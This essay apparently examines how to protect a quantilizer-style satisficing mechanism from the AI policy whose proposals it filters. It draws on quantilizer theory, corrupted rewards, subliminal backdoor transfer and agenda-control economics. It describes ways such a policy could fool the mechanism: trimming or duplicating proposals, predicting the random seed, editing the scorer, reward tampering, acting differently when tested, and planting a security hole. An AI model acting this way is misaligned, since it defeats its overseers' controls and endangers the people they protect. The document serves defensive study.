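# Protecting an external satisficing mechanism from the AI policy it constrains

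## What is an external satisficing mechanism, and why would it need protecting?

An external satisficing mechanism sits between an AI system and the world and holds the system to choices that are good enough, instead of the best it can find. The AI system, here called the policy, writes proposals. Separate code scores them, discards those below a threshold and picks one of the rest at random. This is meant to make it rare for the code to pick a plan that scores very well but does terrible damage. It only works if the policy does not tamper with the mechanism, and the policy is often well placed to do so.

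### Satisficing, mild optimization and quantilizers

The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon. Textbook rational choice requires a person to know every option, work out what each would lead to and compare all the results on one scale. Simon argued in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), that people can't do this. They form an idea of how good an option they ought to find, then search and take the first one that meets that standard.

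Simon saw satisficing as a way to cope with limited knowledge and computing power. AI safety researchers, by contrast, like it because they worry about systems that search too well. Any score a designer writes down leaves something out, and a strong enough search tends to find options that score highly but that the designer doesn't want. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

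*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a text generator produces output A 49% of the time, output B 49% of the time and output C 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward model appears reliable on common outputs because it ranks A above B, but a maximizer always picks C, which has the highest reward score but the lowest true quality. With a threshold of 0.6, A and C both pass, and a random draw that keeps the generator's original odds picks C about 4% of the time (2 parts in 51). The source of the odds matters a lot, since a draw that gave A and C equal odds would pick C half the time.

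Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, formalize the general worry. Their intuition is that large-scale damage takes competence. A humanoid robot running on a random, untrained network falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective rearranges the world to suit it. They prove that an objective safe for a very capable maximizer would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want, and that an objective with only a little of that information can still beat an uninformed baseline if the optimization is weak enough. The first proof makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome (or one cluster of similar outcomes) reveals nothing about the value of another. The second shows only that some suitable objective and level of optimization exist. Still, the results give a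 reason to think that limiting optimization can be valuable in its own right.

The worry does not depend on superintelligence either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading language models in small text-based worlds. The models often earned a high visible reward while failing a hidden safety objective, even though nobody had trained them on those tasks. These are toy settings, and the paper leaves open whether the result carries over to agents that write code or use tools.

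Mild optimization is the general name for any method that deliberately stops short of pursuing a goal as far as possible. GreaterWrong's community wiki entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without going to enormous lengths to raise the probability that the car is pink from 0.999 to 0.9999.

Satisficing doesn't quite deliver this. Suppose the rule is to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car. Modest plans pass, but so does a plan that uses the planet's resources to reach 99.999999%. A satisficer that can rewrite itself might replace itself with a maximizer, since a maximizer would also meet the threshold. The wiki entry allows an exception for systems whose thinking consists entirely of fixed, known algorithms that never maximize. An external mechanism only partly qualifies,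 because its selection step is fixed and known but the policy that writes the proposals is neither.

A quantilizer is a more careful version of the same idea. It starts from a base distribution, a trusted source of options with their probabilities, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks those options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, say the top tenth. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Jessica Taylor's work on the design, explains that strategies that are bizarre by the standards of the base distribution stay unlikely even if they score very well. If the base distribution is a good one, these strategies include building a maximizer to do the job. The summary also reports Taylor's proof that the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of relying on the base distribution alone.

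### How far the idea has got in practice

The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) did not expect satisficers or quantilizers to be cost-effective, because both restrict a system's planning on every task, including those where full effort would do no harm. They added that researchers had not tried most ways of limiting optimization in frontier systems, with the notable exception of a training method that ignores long-run outcomes and relies on an overseer's approval of each step.

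Some of this has changed since then, though mostly in minor ways. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds to language models as they generate text. The method still maximizes a main objective such as helpfulness, and only requires secondary ones such as harmlessness to meet a threshold. In a pilot test with a harmlessness score running from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses that scored −12 or better to be harmless. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reasoning models, where the share of safe responses climbs steeply up to the threshold and then levels off at around 90%. So there is some evidence that raising the safety score past the threshold helps little. But up to a tenth of the responses that passed were still harmful, and neither method limits how far it pursues the main objective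 or picks at random among acceptable answers.

Developers already use softer limits routinely. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often penalize a language model during training for drifting too far from its original version, or stop training early. The quantilizer now seems to be mainly a reference point, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) still cites it as a proposed alternative to maximizers.

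### The pipeline, with an example

Suppose a firm asks an AI for plans to cut a data centre's electricity bill and will accept any plan that saves at least 10%. Of the 1,000 feasible plans, 100 save enough, and one of those 100 is harmful. Perhaps it saves power by switching off the cooling that keeps the backup batteries from catching fire. The saving is real, so a scorer that only estimates savings would not penalise the plan for the harm.

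1. The policy writes proposals, up to some fixed number. Ideally they cover all 1,000 plans.
2. The scorer, which can be a program, another model or a person, estimates how much each plan would save.
3. The threshold removes the 900 plans that save less than 10%.
4. The random draw picks one of the remaining 100, each with the same chance. If no plan has passed, the mechanism does nothing.
5. The selection code, which applies the threshold and makes the draw, passes the winner on to whoever or whatever carries it out.

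An honest draw picks the harmful plan 1% of the time. A maximizer picks whichever plan saves the most power, so if that is the harmful plan, it picks it every time. This could happen because turning off safety equipment can be a very good way to save power.

Simon's satisficing decision maker takes the first acceptable option, so the order of the options determines the choice. This mechanism draws at random instead, because the policy could set the order and so control the choice. Simon also observed that people's standards rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. An external mechanism probably should not copy this, because a threshold that followed recent scores would depend on what the policy had been submitting.

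The policy could still influence the result in several places, most obviously the proposal set. A quantilizer samples from a source its designers trust, but here the options come from the policy that the mechanism is meant to constrain. The policy can leave out harmless plans or submit a harmful one several times in different words, and it needs no special access to do so because its job is to write the proposals.

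The random draw is harder for the policy to influence, but it might still be possible. Computers usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting value. If the policy can set or predict that value, and can also decide where each plan sits in the list, it may be able to determine which plan is drawn, even though the draw looks random to everyone else.

The scorer and the selection code are vulnerable too. The scorer has to read what the policy wrote, so misleading text can distort its scores. Both are also software, which an AI agent with the wrong permissions could edit. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the tests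 still pass. This hypothetical scenario illustrates reward tampering, which means changing the process that computes a system's score, or the information fed into it, instead of doing the task well.

Another gap is that the mechanism chooses a plan but doesn't control what happens afterward. If the policy also carries out the plan, someone has to check separately that it does what it proposed.

### Why this becomes a question of security

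A person who satisfices has adopted the rule as their own, but an AI policy constrained by an external mechanism need not share the mechanism's rule. Installing a threshold and a random draw does not change the policy's own tendencies. The policy could still be a pure maximizer that treats the selection code as just another part of its environment.

The pipeline would also be less tidy on real computers than it looks as a list. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two imaginary agents in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei plays a video game and can affect it only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, and has no fixed set of controls. The numbered steps above treat the policy as if it were Alexei, able to act only by submitting proposals. A policy that runs on the firm's servers, writes files and calls other programs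 is more like Emmy. Whether it can touch the selection code depends on how engineers have set up those servers, not on the satisficing rule.

Accidental and deliberate faults call for different defences. Suppose a bug makes the draw more likely to pick the 37th plan in the list. If nobody exploits the bug, the harmful plan is no more likely than any other acceptable plan to be in that position, and its chance of being picked stays at about 1%. A policy that has noticed the bug can put the harmful plan there on purpose. Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction between mistakes, where the AI does not know that its output will cause harm, and misalignment, where it does know and goes against its developer's intent. Ordinary engineering practice such as testing works well against mistakes. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and recommend treating the AI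 as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be working against the company, by limiting its access to the minimum, logging what it does and watching for odd behaviour.

Why would a policy interfere at all? There are two quite different answers, and people often run them together.

One is that training rewarded it. Suppose the firm trained its policy by giving it a point each time one of its plans cleared the 10% threshold. Inflating the estimated savings would earn points, and so would tampering with the scorer. Training would strengthen whichever the policy happened to try. Such a policy has no preference about which plan is drawn and needs no aim beyond the points. Shah and colleagues call this specification gaming, where the reward or training data encourage something the designers did not want.

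The other answer is that interfering serves a goal of the policy's own. This can come from what they call goal misgeneralization, where a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training data and then pursues it in new situations. They describe a hypothetical coding system that learns the goal of getting its changes deployed, when the designers wanted it to write good code. While humans review its code, it takes shortcuts they are unlikely to notice, such as writing tests that are too easy to pass, and the developers come to trust it. Once it has more freedom, it slips in a security hole that lets it deploy code without review. A policy like this would have a strong reason to influence which electricity plan wins if one of the plans gave it control of the building's systems.

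A better reward can remove the incentive for specification gaming, but it may do little about a harmful long-term goal that the policy already has, especially if the policy behaves well whenever someone is checking. Shah and colleagues regard specification gaming as very common and hard to avoid. They are much less sure about harmful long-term goals, which they consider anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model and on how people use it. The two problems can also be hard to tell apart. In one experiment they cite, models that had learned minor gaming, such as flattery, occasionally went on to alter the code that set their own reward.

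How much a policy can do with either motive depends partly on its situational awareness, meaning its knowledge of what it is and of how its developers train, test and deploy it. Reward-driven interference needs little of this, because trial and error during training will find tricks that increase reward. For deliberate interference, the policy has to know that a scorer, a threshold and a draw determine which of its proposals is carried out, and it helps to know whether the current request is a test. A policy that could tell might submit all 1,000 plans during testing and a carefully trimmed list once the firm relied on it. The firm's test records would then show the harmful plan coming up at the expected rate of 1%.

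## What must be true of the proposals for random choice among them to be safe?

Jessica Taylor's bound on quantilizers limits how much a random draw can amplify harm already in the base distribution, but not how much harm that distribution contains. The bound is therefore useful only if the base distribution is fairly harmless and the policy cannot change it.

### Taylor's bound

Let D(a) be the probability that the base distribution D gives to an option a. The options in a q-quantilizer's top fraction have a total probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. If a human would write a certain plan 0.1% of the time and q is 0.1, the quantilizer picks that plan 1% of the time if it makes the top tenth, and otherwise never. (An option that straddles the cut-off gets something in between.) So for every option

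Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's 2016 results and builds the rest of the theory on this inequality.

Now suppose each option has a cost that the score may miss completely, and that no cost is negative. Then

expected cost of Q = Σ Q(a) × cost(a) ≤ Σ (D(a) / q) × cost(a) = (expected cost of D) / q

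The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the score. The bound would hold even if the score ranked the most harmful options highest, which is the main attraction of the design.

In the electricity example, a base that gives every plan the same chance has a harm rate of 0.1%. With q at 0.1, the bound is 0.1% / 0.1 = 1%, which is exactly how often an honest draw picks the harmful plan.

If the policy supplies the base and writes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful, the base harm rate is 2% and the bound rises to 20%. If all 20 pass the threshold, the draw picks a harmful plan one time in five. The scorer, threshold and random draw work as before, and the theorem still holds.

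If the threshold is fixed, q is the share of the base that passes it. Suppose the firm raises the required savings to 20%, and only five plans pass, including the harmful one. Now q is 0.005, the multiplier is 200 rather than 10, and the draw selects the harmful plan 20% of the time. Raising the standard for an acceptable plan can therefore make the draw more dangerous, even if the proposals stay the same.

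### What else the bound takes for granted

The guarantee depends on costs never being negative. Suppose one plan in ten does 9 units of hidden damage and the other nine each do 1 unit of hidden good. The base then has an average hidden cost of zero and looks safe. But if the damaging plan has the best score, a 0.1-quantilizer picks it every time, and the expected cost is 9. Carey's version of the theorem allows for this by adding a penalty that grows with the largest possible hidden benefit. If hidden benefits have no limit, the guarantee fails, and if hidden harms have no limit either, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee.

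The bound also gives no useful guarantee for options that the base would never produce. Carey proves that a strategy which gives any probability to such an option can do arbitrarily badly. This matters for an external mechanism because a capable policy may well propose plans that no human engineer would think of. Picking the single option with the best mix of a high score and a resemblance to human behaviour also has no guarantee when options vary continuously, because each exact option then has a base probability of zero.

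Repeated use is another weak point. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. This could happen if, for example, a disaster takes three particular choices in a row, each of which a human would make 1% of the time. A human would cause the disaster one time in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks those choices highly makes each of them 10% of the time, so it causes the disaster one time in a thousand. The disaster becomes 1,000 times as likely, although each choice is only 10 times as likely. Quantilizing over the whole three-step plan at once would bring the multiplier for the disaster back to 10, but that requires a base distribution over whole plans, which is harder to obtain.

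Finally, the bound is a multiple of the expected error, which somebody has to know. Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it, and they ask how anyone would estimate the expected error. It would take about 3,000 harmless samples in a row to be 95% confident that the harm rate is no higher than 0.1%, even if the testers recognize harm when they see it. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating.

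Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks (driving a car up a hill, hopping and video pinball), each with a flawed score. In the hopping task, the score rewarded leaning forward, and a system trained to maximize it leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers built from human demonstrations beat the maximizers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the humans, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, although it was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The bound did not strictly apply to these quantilizers, because they learned from samples of human play and could only approximate the ideal. The experiments are small, but they suggest that much of the safety comes from the human base, and that selecting from it helps only sometimes.

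### Why draw at random instead of taking the best?

A simpler system would take n samples from the base and use the one with the highest score. If a share p of the base is harmful and harmful options score highest, this system picks a harmful option whenever at least one turns up, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, that is 63%. With 500 samples it is over 99%.

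A second system takes the same 100 samples but draws at random from the ten with the highest scores. On average one of the 100 is harmful, so the chance of drawing a harmful one is at most 10%. If the system takes 500 samples and draws from the top 50, the limit is still 10%. Taking more samples makes the first system more dangerous but doesn't raise the second system's limit, as long as it draws from the same top fraction.

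But taking the best of a few samples also limits the risk. An option can be chosen only if it is sampled, and with n samples the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. So the best of 10 samples has the same tenfold limit as a 0.1-quantilizer. Random choice is worthwhile when the search is large, and an AI policy can easily produce a very large number of proposals.

### When the scores themselves are corrupt

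Taylor's bound treats harm as something the score leaves out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers a slightly different problem, in which the score is right in most situations and badly wrong in a few. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

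The model has a set of states, each with a true reward and an observed reward between 0 and 1. In a corrupt state the two differ. The agent sees only the observed reward and does not know which states are corrupt. Its performance is measured by regret, the true reward it loses per step compared with an agent that knows the truth. Without some limit on corruption the problem is hopeless, since the robot can't rule out that the shower reading is right and all the others are wrong.

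Besides giving the agent better feedback, they try randomization. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ, picks one of these at random and stays there. The theorem about it needs several assumptions:

- At most a share c of the states is corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in whichever it likes.
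- Good states are plentiful. For any level δ, at most a share δ of the states has a true reward below it, so at least half the states have a reward of at least 1/2.

The proof is short. At least a share 1 − δ of the states reaches the threshold, and at most a share c is corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most c / (1 − δ). In the worst case a corrupt state is worth nothing and every other state on the list is worth exactly δ. The expected true reward is then at least δ × (1 − c / (1 − δ)). The best choice of threshold is δ = 1 − √c, which gives

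regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √c)²

| Share of states that is corrupt | Best threshold | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret close to 1, and that a more careful agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can too. Randomizing is much better than either when one state in 1,000 is corrupt, but when one in ten is corrupt, the randomizing agent may still lose more than half of the available reward.

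Everitt and colleagues admit that, outside toy problems, an agent can rarely stay wherever it likes. For an external mechanism that picks one plan and stops, this matters less than the assumption that good options are plentiful. Only a tenth of the electricity plans pass the threshold, so corruption that affects one plan in 1,000 overall can affect one in 100 of those that pass, and corruption that affects one in ten could account for all of them.

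Everitt and colleagues use an analogy with Quicksort to explain why adding randomness improves a worst case. Quicksort is a sorting method that is usually fast but very slow on certain inputs, and shuffling the input first protects against someone who has chosen one of those on purpose. Similarly, a random choice helps because corrupt states tend to be exactly the ones a maximizer would choose. It would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random.

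That protection depends on the number of corrupt options staying small. In another example, one action leads to a good state, and a large number of other actions all lead to the same corrupt state, which has a slightly higher observed reward. Methods that randomize the choice of action nearly always end up in the corrupt state because so many actions lead there. The quantilizing agent picks between the two states instead of among the actions, so it ends up in the corrupt state only half the time.

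An external mechanism that draws from a list of written proposals is less safe. Twenty descriptions of the harmful electricity plan count as 20 entries in the draw, even though they all lead to the same fire. Randomness protects against corrupt options that are placed by bad luck, but not against a policy that can add more of them. (How far a policy could steer the result through its choice of proposals is a separate question.) Everitt and colleagues have a more general method, which ensures that the candidates get their reward from different states, but they describe it as impractical because it involves estimating the value of every possible way of behaving.

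### Where could a trusted base come from?

The obvious approach is for the firm to ask its own engineers for plans and let the mechanism choose among them. The engineers would make some mistakes, but the firm already tolerates these, and a 0.1-quantilizer would make them at most ten times as common. However, writing 1,000 plans by hand for every decision would defeat the purpose of using an AI.

So in practice the base would probably be a model that imitates people. But a near-perfect model of one engineer would repeatedly write the plan that engineer was going to write, leaving the mechanism little to select from. Some variety has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from imitating many engineers. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who has proposed making AIs risk-averse said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. It is easier to approximate one by sampling from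 an imitative model, scoring the samples and drawing from the top tenth, but the result is only as trustworthy as the model.

Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that the selection step adds much. Jermyn considers a language model trained on human writing and prompted to describe how a good person would carry out a task. If q is close to 1, the system does roughly what a random good person would do. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution. Lowering q makes impressive results more likely by favoring rarer samples, some of which are dangerous. The model might play an extremely capable biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier, or a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist. On this view, a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model roughly to the extent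 that it is more powerful.

Jermyn also objects that taking 1/q samples to get one answer requires a lot of computing power, while the gain in selection is only logarithmic. Ten samples give about 3.3 bits of selection, and 1,000 samples give about 10. The same computing power may well be better used to run a bigger model or train it for longer.

One reply is that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't built on imitation, not to make generative models safer, and that they are for tasks where the training data are safe and a little filtering is enough. On this view, the trade-off between power and safety is fairly unimportant compared with the risk that the training data aren't safe in the first place. The reply also includes a suggestion to train a second model on the filtered outputs, so that the filtering doesn't have to happen every time.

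This seems right. A tenfold limit on harm is valuable if the alternative is a maximizer, but not much use to someone who would otherwise sample from the imitative model. But the reply also makes safety depend entirely on the training data.

Another commenter objects that the guarantee vanishes if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit, and Jermyn agrees that useful limits are doubtful. Carey's theorem instead needs a limit on hidden benefits and a base whose average cost is small. The objection still has some force in practice, because if a single sample could be catastrophic enough, no realistic number of harmless samples would show that the average cost is small.

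Prompting is a form of selection, and it can leave the safety guarantee too weak to be useful before any scoring begins. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) suggests that language models can count as quantilizers of human text, but with a very low q, equal to the chance that a human would have written the prompt. If only one document in a million would open that way, the text that follows could be up to a million times as common as it is in human writing generally. Asking for a plan by "an extremely capable person" therefore carries some risk, because it draws on a part of the base distribution where nobody may have measured the harm rate.

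A third commenter proposes training a model on its own outputs, so that its version of a pretty good biologist slowly improves and nobody ever has to draw a rare sample from it. Jermyn isn't reassured, since there could be a smooth path from an average human to a very dangerous model. The proposal would also gradually turn the base from a record of what people do into a record of what AIs do.

### AI output in the training data

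That can happen without anyone intending it, because a model trained on recent text learns partly from other models. If the text contains bad plans written by AIs, a model that imitates the text will sometimes write bad plans, though developers can at least look for those. More strangely, harmless-looking text might also pass on a tendency of the model that wrote it.

Researchers call this subliminal learning, and Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the trait too. The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model (here, the model that developers start from before further training), but not when they came from different ones.

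A love of owls would be harmless in a base distribution, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested whether more worrying traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way in *Beyond Owls* (2026). They pushed a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where the only way to win is to hack the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They then trained students on 100,000 number sequences from that teacher. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers that had not been pushed to cheat showed no increase.

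Under Taylor's bound, a fivefold rise in the base rate raises the limit on harm fivefold. These rates are already too high for the bound to be useful, since even the original 10.9% gives a limit above 100% when q is 0.1.

Their backdoor experiment may be more troubling for certifying a base distribution. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students trained on its number sequences, which contained neither names nor French, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name and never to other prompts. If the hidden behaviour were harmful instead of French, a test without the trigger would measure a harm rate of zero, even though the true rate on requests with the trigger could be more than a fifth.

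This evidence has limits. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and do not claim that the effect matters in commercial training. For the chess result and the main backdoor result, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone. The backdoor also passed through plain text, but that took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the French answers peaked at 17%.

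*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the effect is an artifact of the training method. LoRA saves computation by training a small add-on to a model instead of adjusting all its weights. In the paper's experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the whole model was trained. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers about favourite animals when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% with no standing instructions, compared with an original rate of 9%.

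Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for all their students, so their results don't answer this objection. But *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models adopted a trait from such data in a prompt, with no training. So the effect is probably not only a LoRA artifact, though it looks fragile. Training the whole model may be a sensible precaution for a base distribution.

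Cleaning the data is harder, because nothing in it looks suspicious. Weckbecker and colleagues tried to trace a trait back to the examples that caused it, using three methods that estimate how much each piece of data influenced the model. In one model, the best method worked well for a preference for dogs and less well for elephants, and they found no consistent explanation for such differences. Another approach, which looks for the few tokens on which teachers with different preferences would have disagreed, usually worked better. But it requires those other teachers, and someone guarding against an unknown trait won't know which ones to build. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that finds and blocks the transfer without hurting performance on the task, although the traits it describes are again preferences for animals.

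Until such methods are reliable, the simplest precaution is probably to build the base distribution from a different underlying model than the policy. Dubiński and colleagues again found that transfer failed between unrelated models, this time for the skill of counting letters. Unfortunately, the convenient way to get an imitative model is to adapt the one the firm already has, and transfer works best in that case. Using a different model also wouldn't protect against visibly bad plans, since any model can learn from those. And it helps only if the mechanism samples from that separate model instead of from the policy.

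## How much can a policy steer the result by choosing what to propose?

A policy that chooses which acceptable plans enter the draw can largely determine the result. Suppose 100 electricity plans clear the 10% threshold, and 20 of them use a supplier the policy favours. That supplier has a 20% chance of being chosen if the policy submits all 100 plans, but is certain to be chosen if the policy submits only those 20. The draw still gives each submitted plan the same chance, but it no longer affects which supplier is chosen.

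The policy can also be less blatant by submitting the 20 plans along with 20 others, which gives the supplier an even chance and would look like a reasonable mix. The harmful plan's chance also depends on what else is submitted, since it has a 10% chance on a list of ten and is certain to win on its own. All the submitted plans save at least 10%, so the scorer, threshold and draw work as intended and their logs look normal. The firm would have to know which plans are missing to notice anything.

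### Agenda control

Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, with people in place of the AI. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, called the agenda setter, who proposes a public budget that voters can only accept or reject. The agenda setter knows what the voters want and wants the largest budget possible.

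Suppose a single voter's ideal budget is 100 and the voter dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If rejecting the proposal leaves the budget at a fallback of 80, the setter can ask for 120 and the voter will just about accept. If rejection means no budget at all, the setter can get 200. So the setter gains power as the fallback falls further below the voter's ideal. If the fallback is 100 or more, the setter can't get any increase.

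School budgets in Oregon provide some evidence for this. Before 1987, if voters rejected a proposed budget, the school district often got little or none of the funding that depended on the vote. For the next few years, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited setters' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with what would happen if they voted no.

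The fallback in the electricity example is to do nothing. A firm that can't afford its current bill will be tempted to set the threshold so low that almost any proposal passes. If it has a decent plan from its own engineers in reserve, it can insist on a proposal that is better than that plan. Keeping such a plan ready seems like an inexpensive precaution.

A policy may still be able to steer the outcome if it can make a series of proposals, each compared with the last one accepted. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) show that an agenda setter who can do this in a legislature gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting default, for a broad class of preferences. A single voter with fixed preferences would never knowingly agree to end up worse off than at the start, but the finding might be a reason for caution about using a panel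 of scorers that decides by majority vote.

In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) study a situation closer to the external mechanism. A principal lets an agent with different preferences choose a project. The principal can check the chosen project but doesn't know what else was available. In this analogy, the firm is the principal and the policy is the agent.

In an earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) use company mergers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a company has two possible mergers. The first would raise profits by 10 and cost consumers 2, for a total gain of 8. The second would raise profits by 6 and benefit consumers by 4, for a total gain of 10. A regulator who cares about the total would prefer either to no merger. But if the regulator permits both, the company chooses the first, which is more profitable, and the total gain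 is only 8. If the regulator blocks every merger that hurts consumers, the company chooses the second, and the total gain is 10.

So it can be worth forbidding some options that are good in themselves. The drawback is that the regulator sometimes gets nothing, because the merger worth 8 may be the only one available. In Armstrong and Vickers's model, the best rule sets a minimum standard that varies with how much the agent stands to gain. The electricity firm could similarly require savings of 15% from plans that use the favoured supplier. But it would have to know that the policy favours that supplier, and it may not know what an AI policy favours.

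### What a threshold still guarantees

A plain acceptance threshold can limit how much a principal loses by letting an agent choose what to propose. In the main model of Kleinberg and Kleinberg's *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018), the agent looks at n options, drawn independently from the same known distribution, and proposes one. Each option has a value for the principal and a possibly unrelated value for the agent. The principal sees only the proposed option and accepts it if its value to her reaches a threshold. With the right threshold, she gets on average at least half of what she would get by examining all n options herself and taking the best. This is true however misaligned the agent is, and the principal doesn't need to know what the agent wants.

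For the proof, we set the threshold θ so that the best of the n options has a 50% chance of reaching it. The value of the best option is at most θ plus the sum of the amounts by which any options exceed θ.

- Half the time at least one option passes, and the principal gets at least θ. This is worth θ/2 on average.
- For any particular option, there is at least a 50% chance that none of the others passes. If the option itself passes, the agent then has to propose it, and the principal gets all of its excess over θ. On average, this is worth at least half of the total excess.

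Adding these together gives at least half the value of the best option. (If many options have exactly the same value, the threshold needs slightly more care.)

Kleinberg and Kleinberg took the argument from a result about gambling. A gambler sees a series of prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one before seeing the next. By taking the first prize that meets a well-chosen threshold, the gambler wins, on average, at least half of what a prophet who knew all the prizes would win. A selfish agent is like an unfavourable ordering of the prizes, because it goes down its own list of favourites and proposes the first option that the principal will accept.

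A case with two options shows how much the threshold does. Suppose that each option's value to the principal is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that the agent's preferences have nothing to do with this value. Without a threshold the principal gets 0.50 on average, the same as from a random option. With a threshold of t, both options fail with probability t², and otherwise the principal gets an option whose average value is halfway between t and 1. The expected value is

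(1 − t²) × (1 + t) / 2

This is highest at t = 1/3, where it equals 8/9 × 2/3, or about 0.59. Searching alone and taking the better option would give 0.67.

If the agent is hostile and always proposes the worst option that passes, similar arithmetic gives (1 − t)(1 + 4t + t²) / 3, and the best threshold is about 0.41.

| Who chooses between the two options | No threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
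| Agent with unrelated preferences | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Agent who prefers whatever is worst for the principal | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| The principal | 0.67 | not needed |

The threshold matters most when the agent is hostile. It then recovers about two thirds of the loss, compared with just over half when the preferences are unrelated.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that the guarantee of one half can't be improved in general. Suppose there is always a safe option worth 1, which the agent prefers, and one time in 100 there is also a jackpot worth 100. The principal searching alone would average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 2. If she accepts either option from the agent, it always proposes the safe one, and she gets 1. If she accepts only the jackpot, she gets 100 one time in 100, which also averages 1. When the two sides' preferences are independent and values vary continuously, the guarantee rises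 to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

Making acceptance random doesn't improve the worst case either. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020) found in *Delegated Stochastic Probing* that a principal who accepts proposals with a set probability can do much better in some situations than one with a fixed rule, but in other cases she still gets only half.

The guarantee also extends to choosing several options at once. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) proves that the principal can still get half for a large class of such problems, up from the previous guarantee of a quarter, even if the agent's preferences depend on the principal's values in an arbitrary way. In one example, the agent picks two items from three. Two are safe and worth 1 each, and the third is risky, worth 12 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The agent prefers the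 safe items, so the principal gets 2. If she allows at most one safe item, the agent adds the risky one whenever it is worth something, and her average rises to 4, compared with 4.75 if she chose for herself. A firm that carries out several plans at a time could reserve places for different kinds of plan.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem relies on several things the firm may not have. One is knowledge of how many options the agent examines, since the right threshold depends on that number. Suppose the principal expects two options and sets the threshold at 1/3, but a hostile agent secretly examines thousands. The agent will almost certainly find an option to propose that is worth barely more than 1/3, while a principal who searched as widely would get close to 1. For 1,000 options, the threshold in the proof would be about 0.999. An AI policy can consider a huge number of plans,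 and the firm may have little idea how many.

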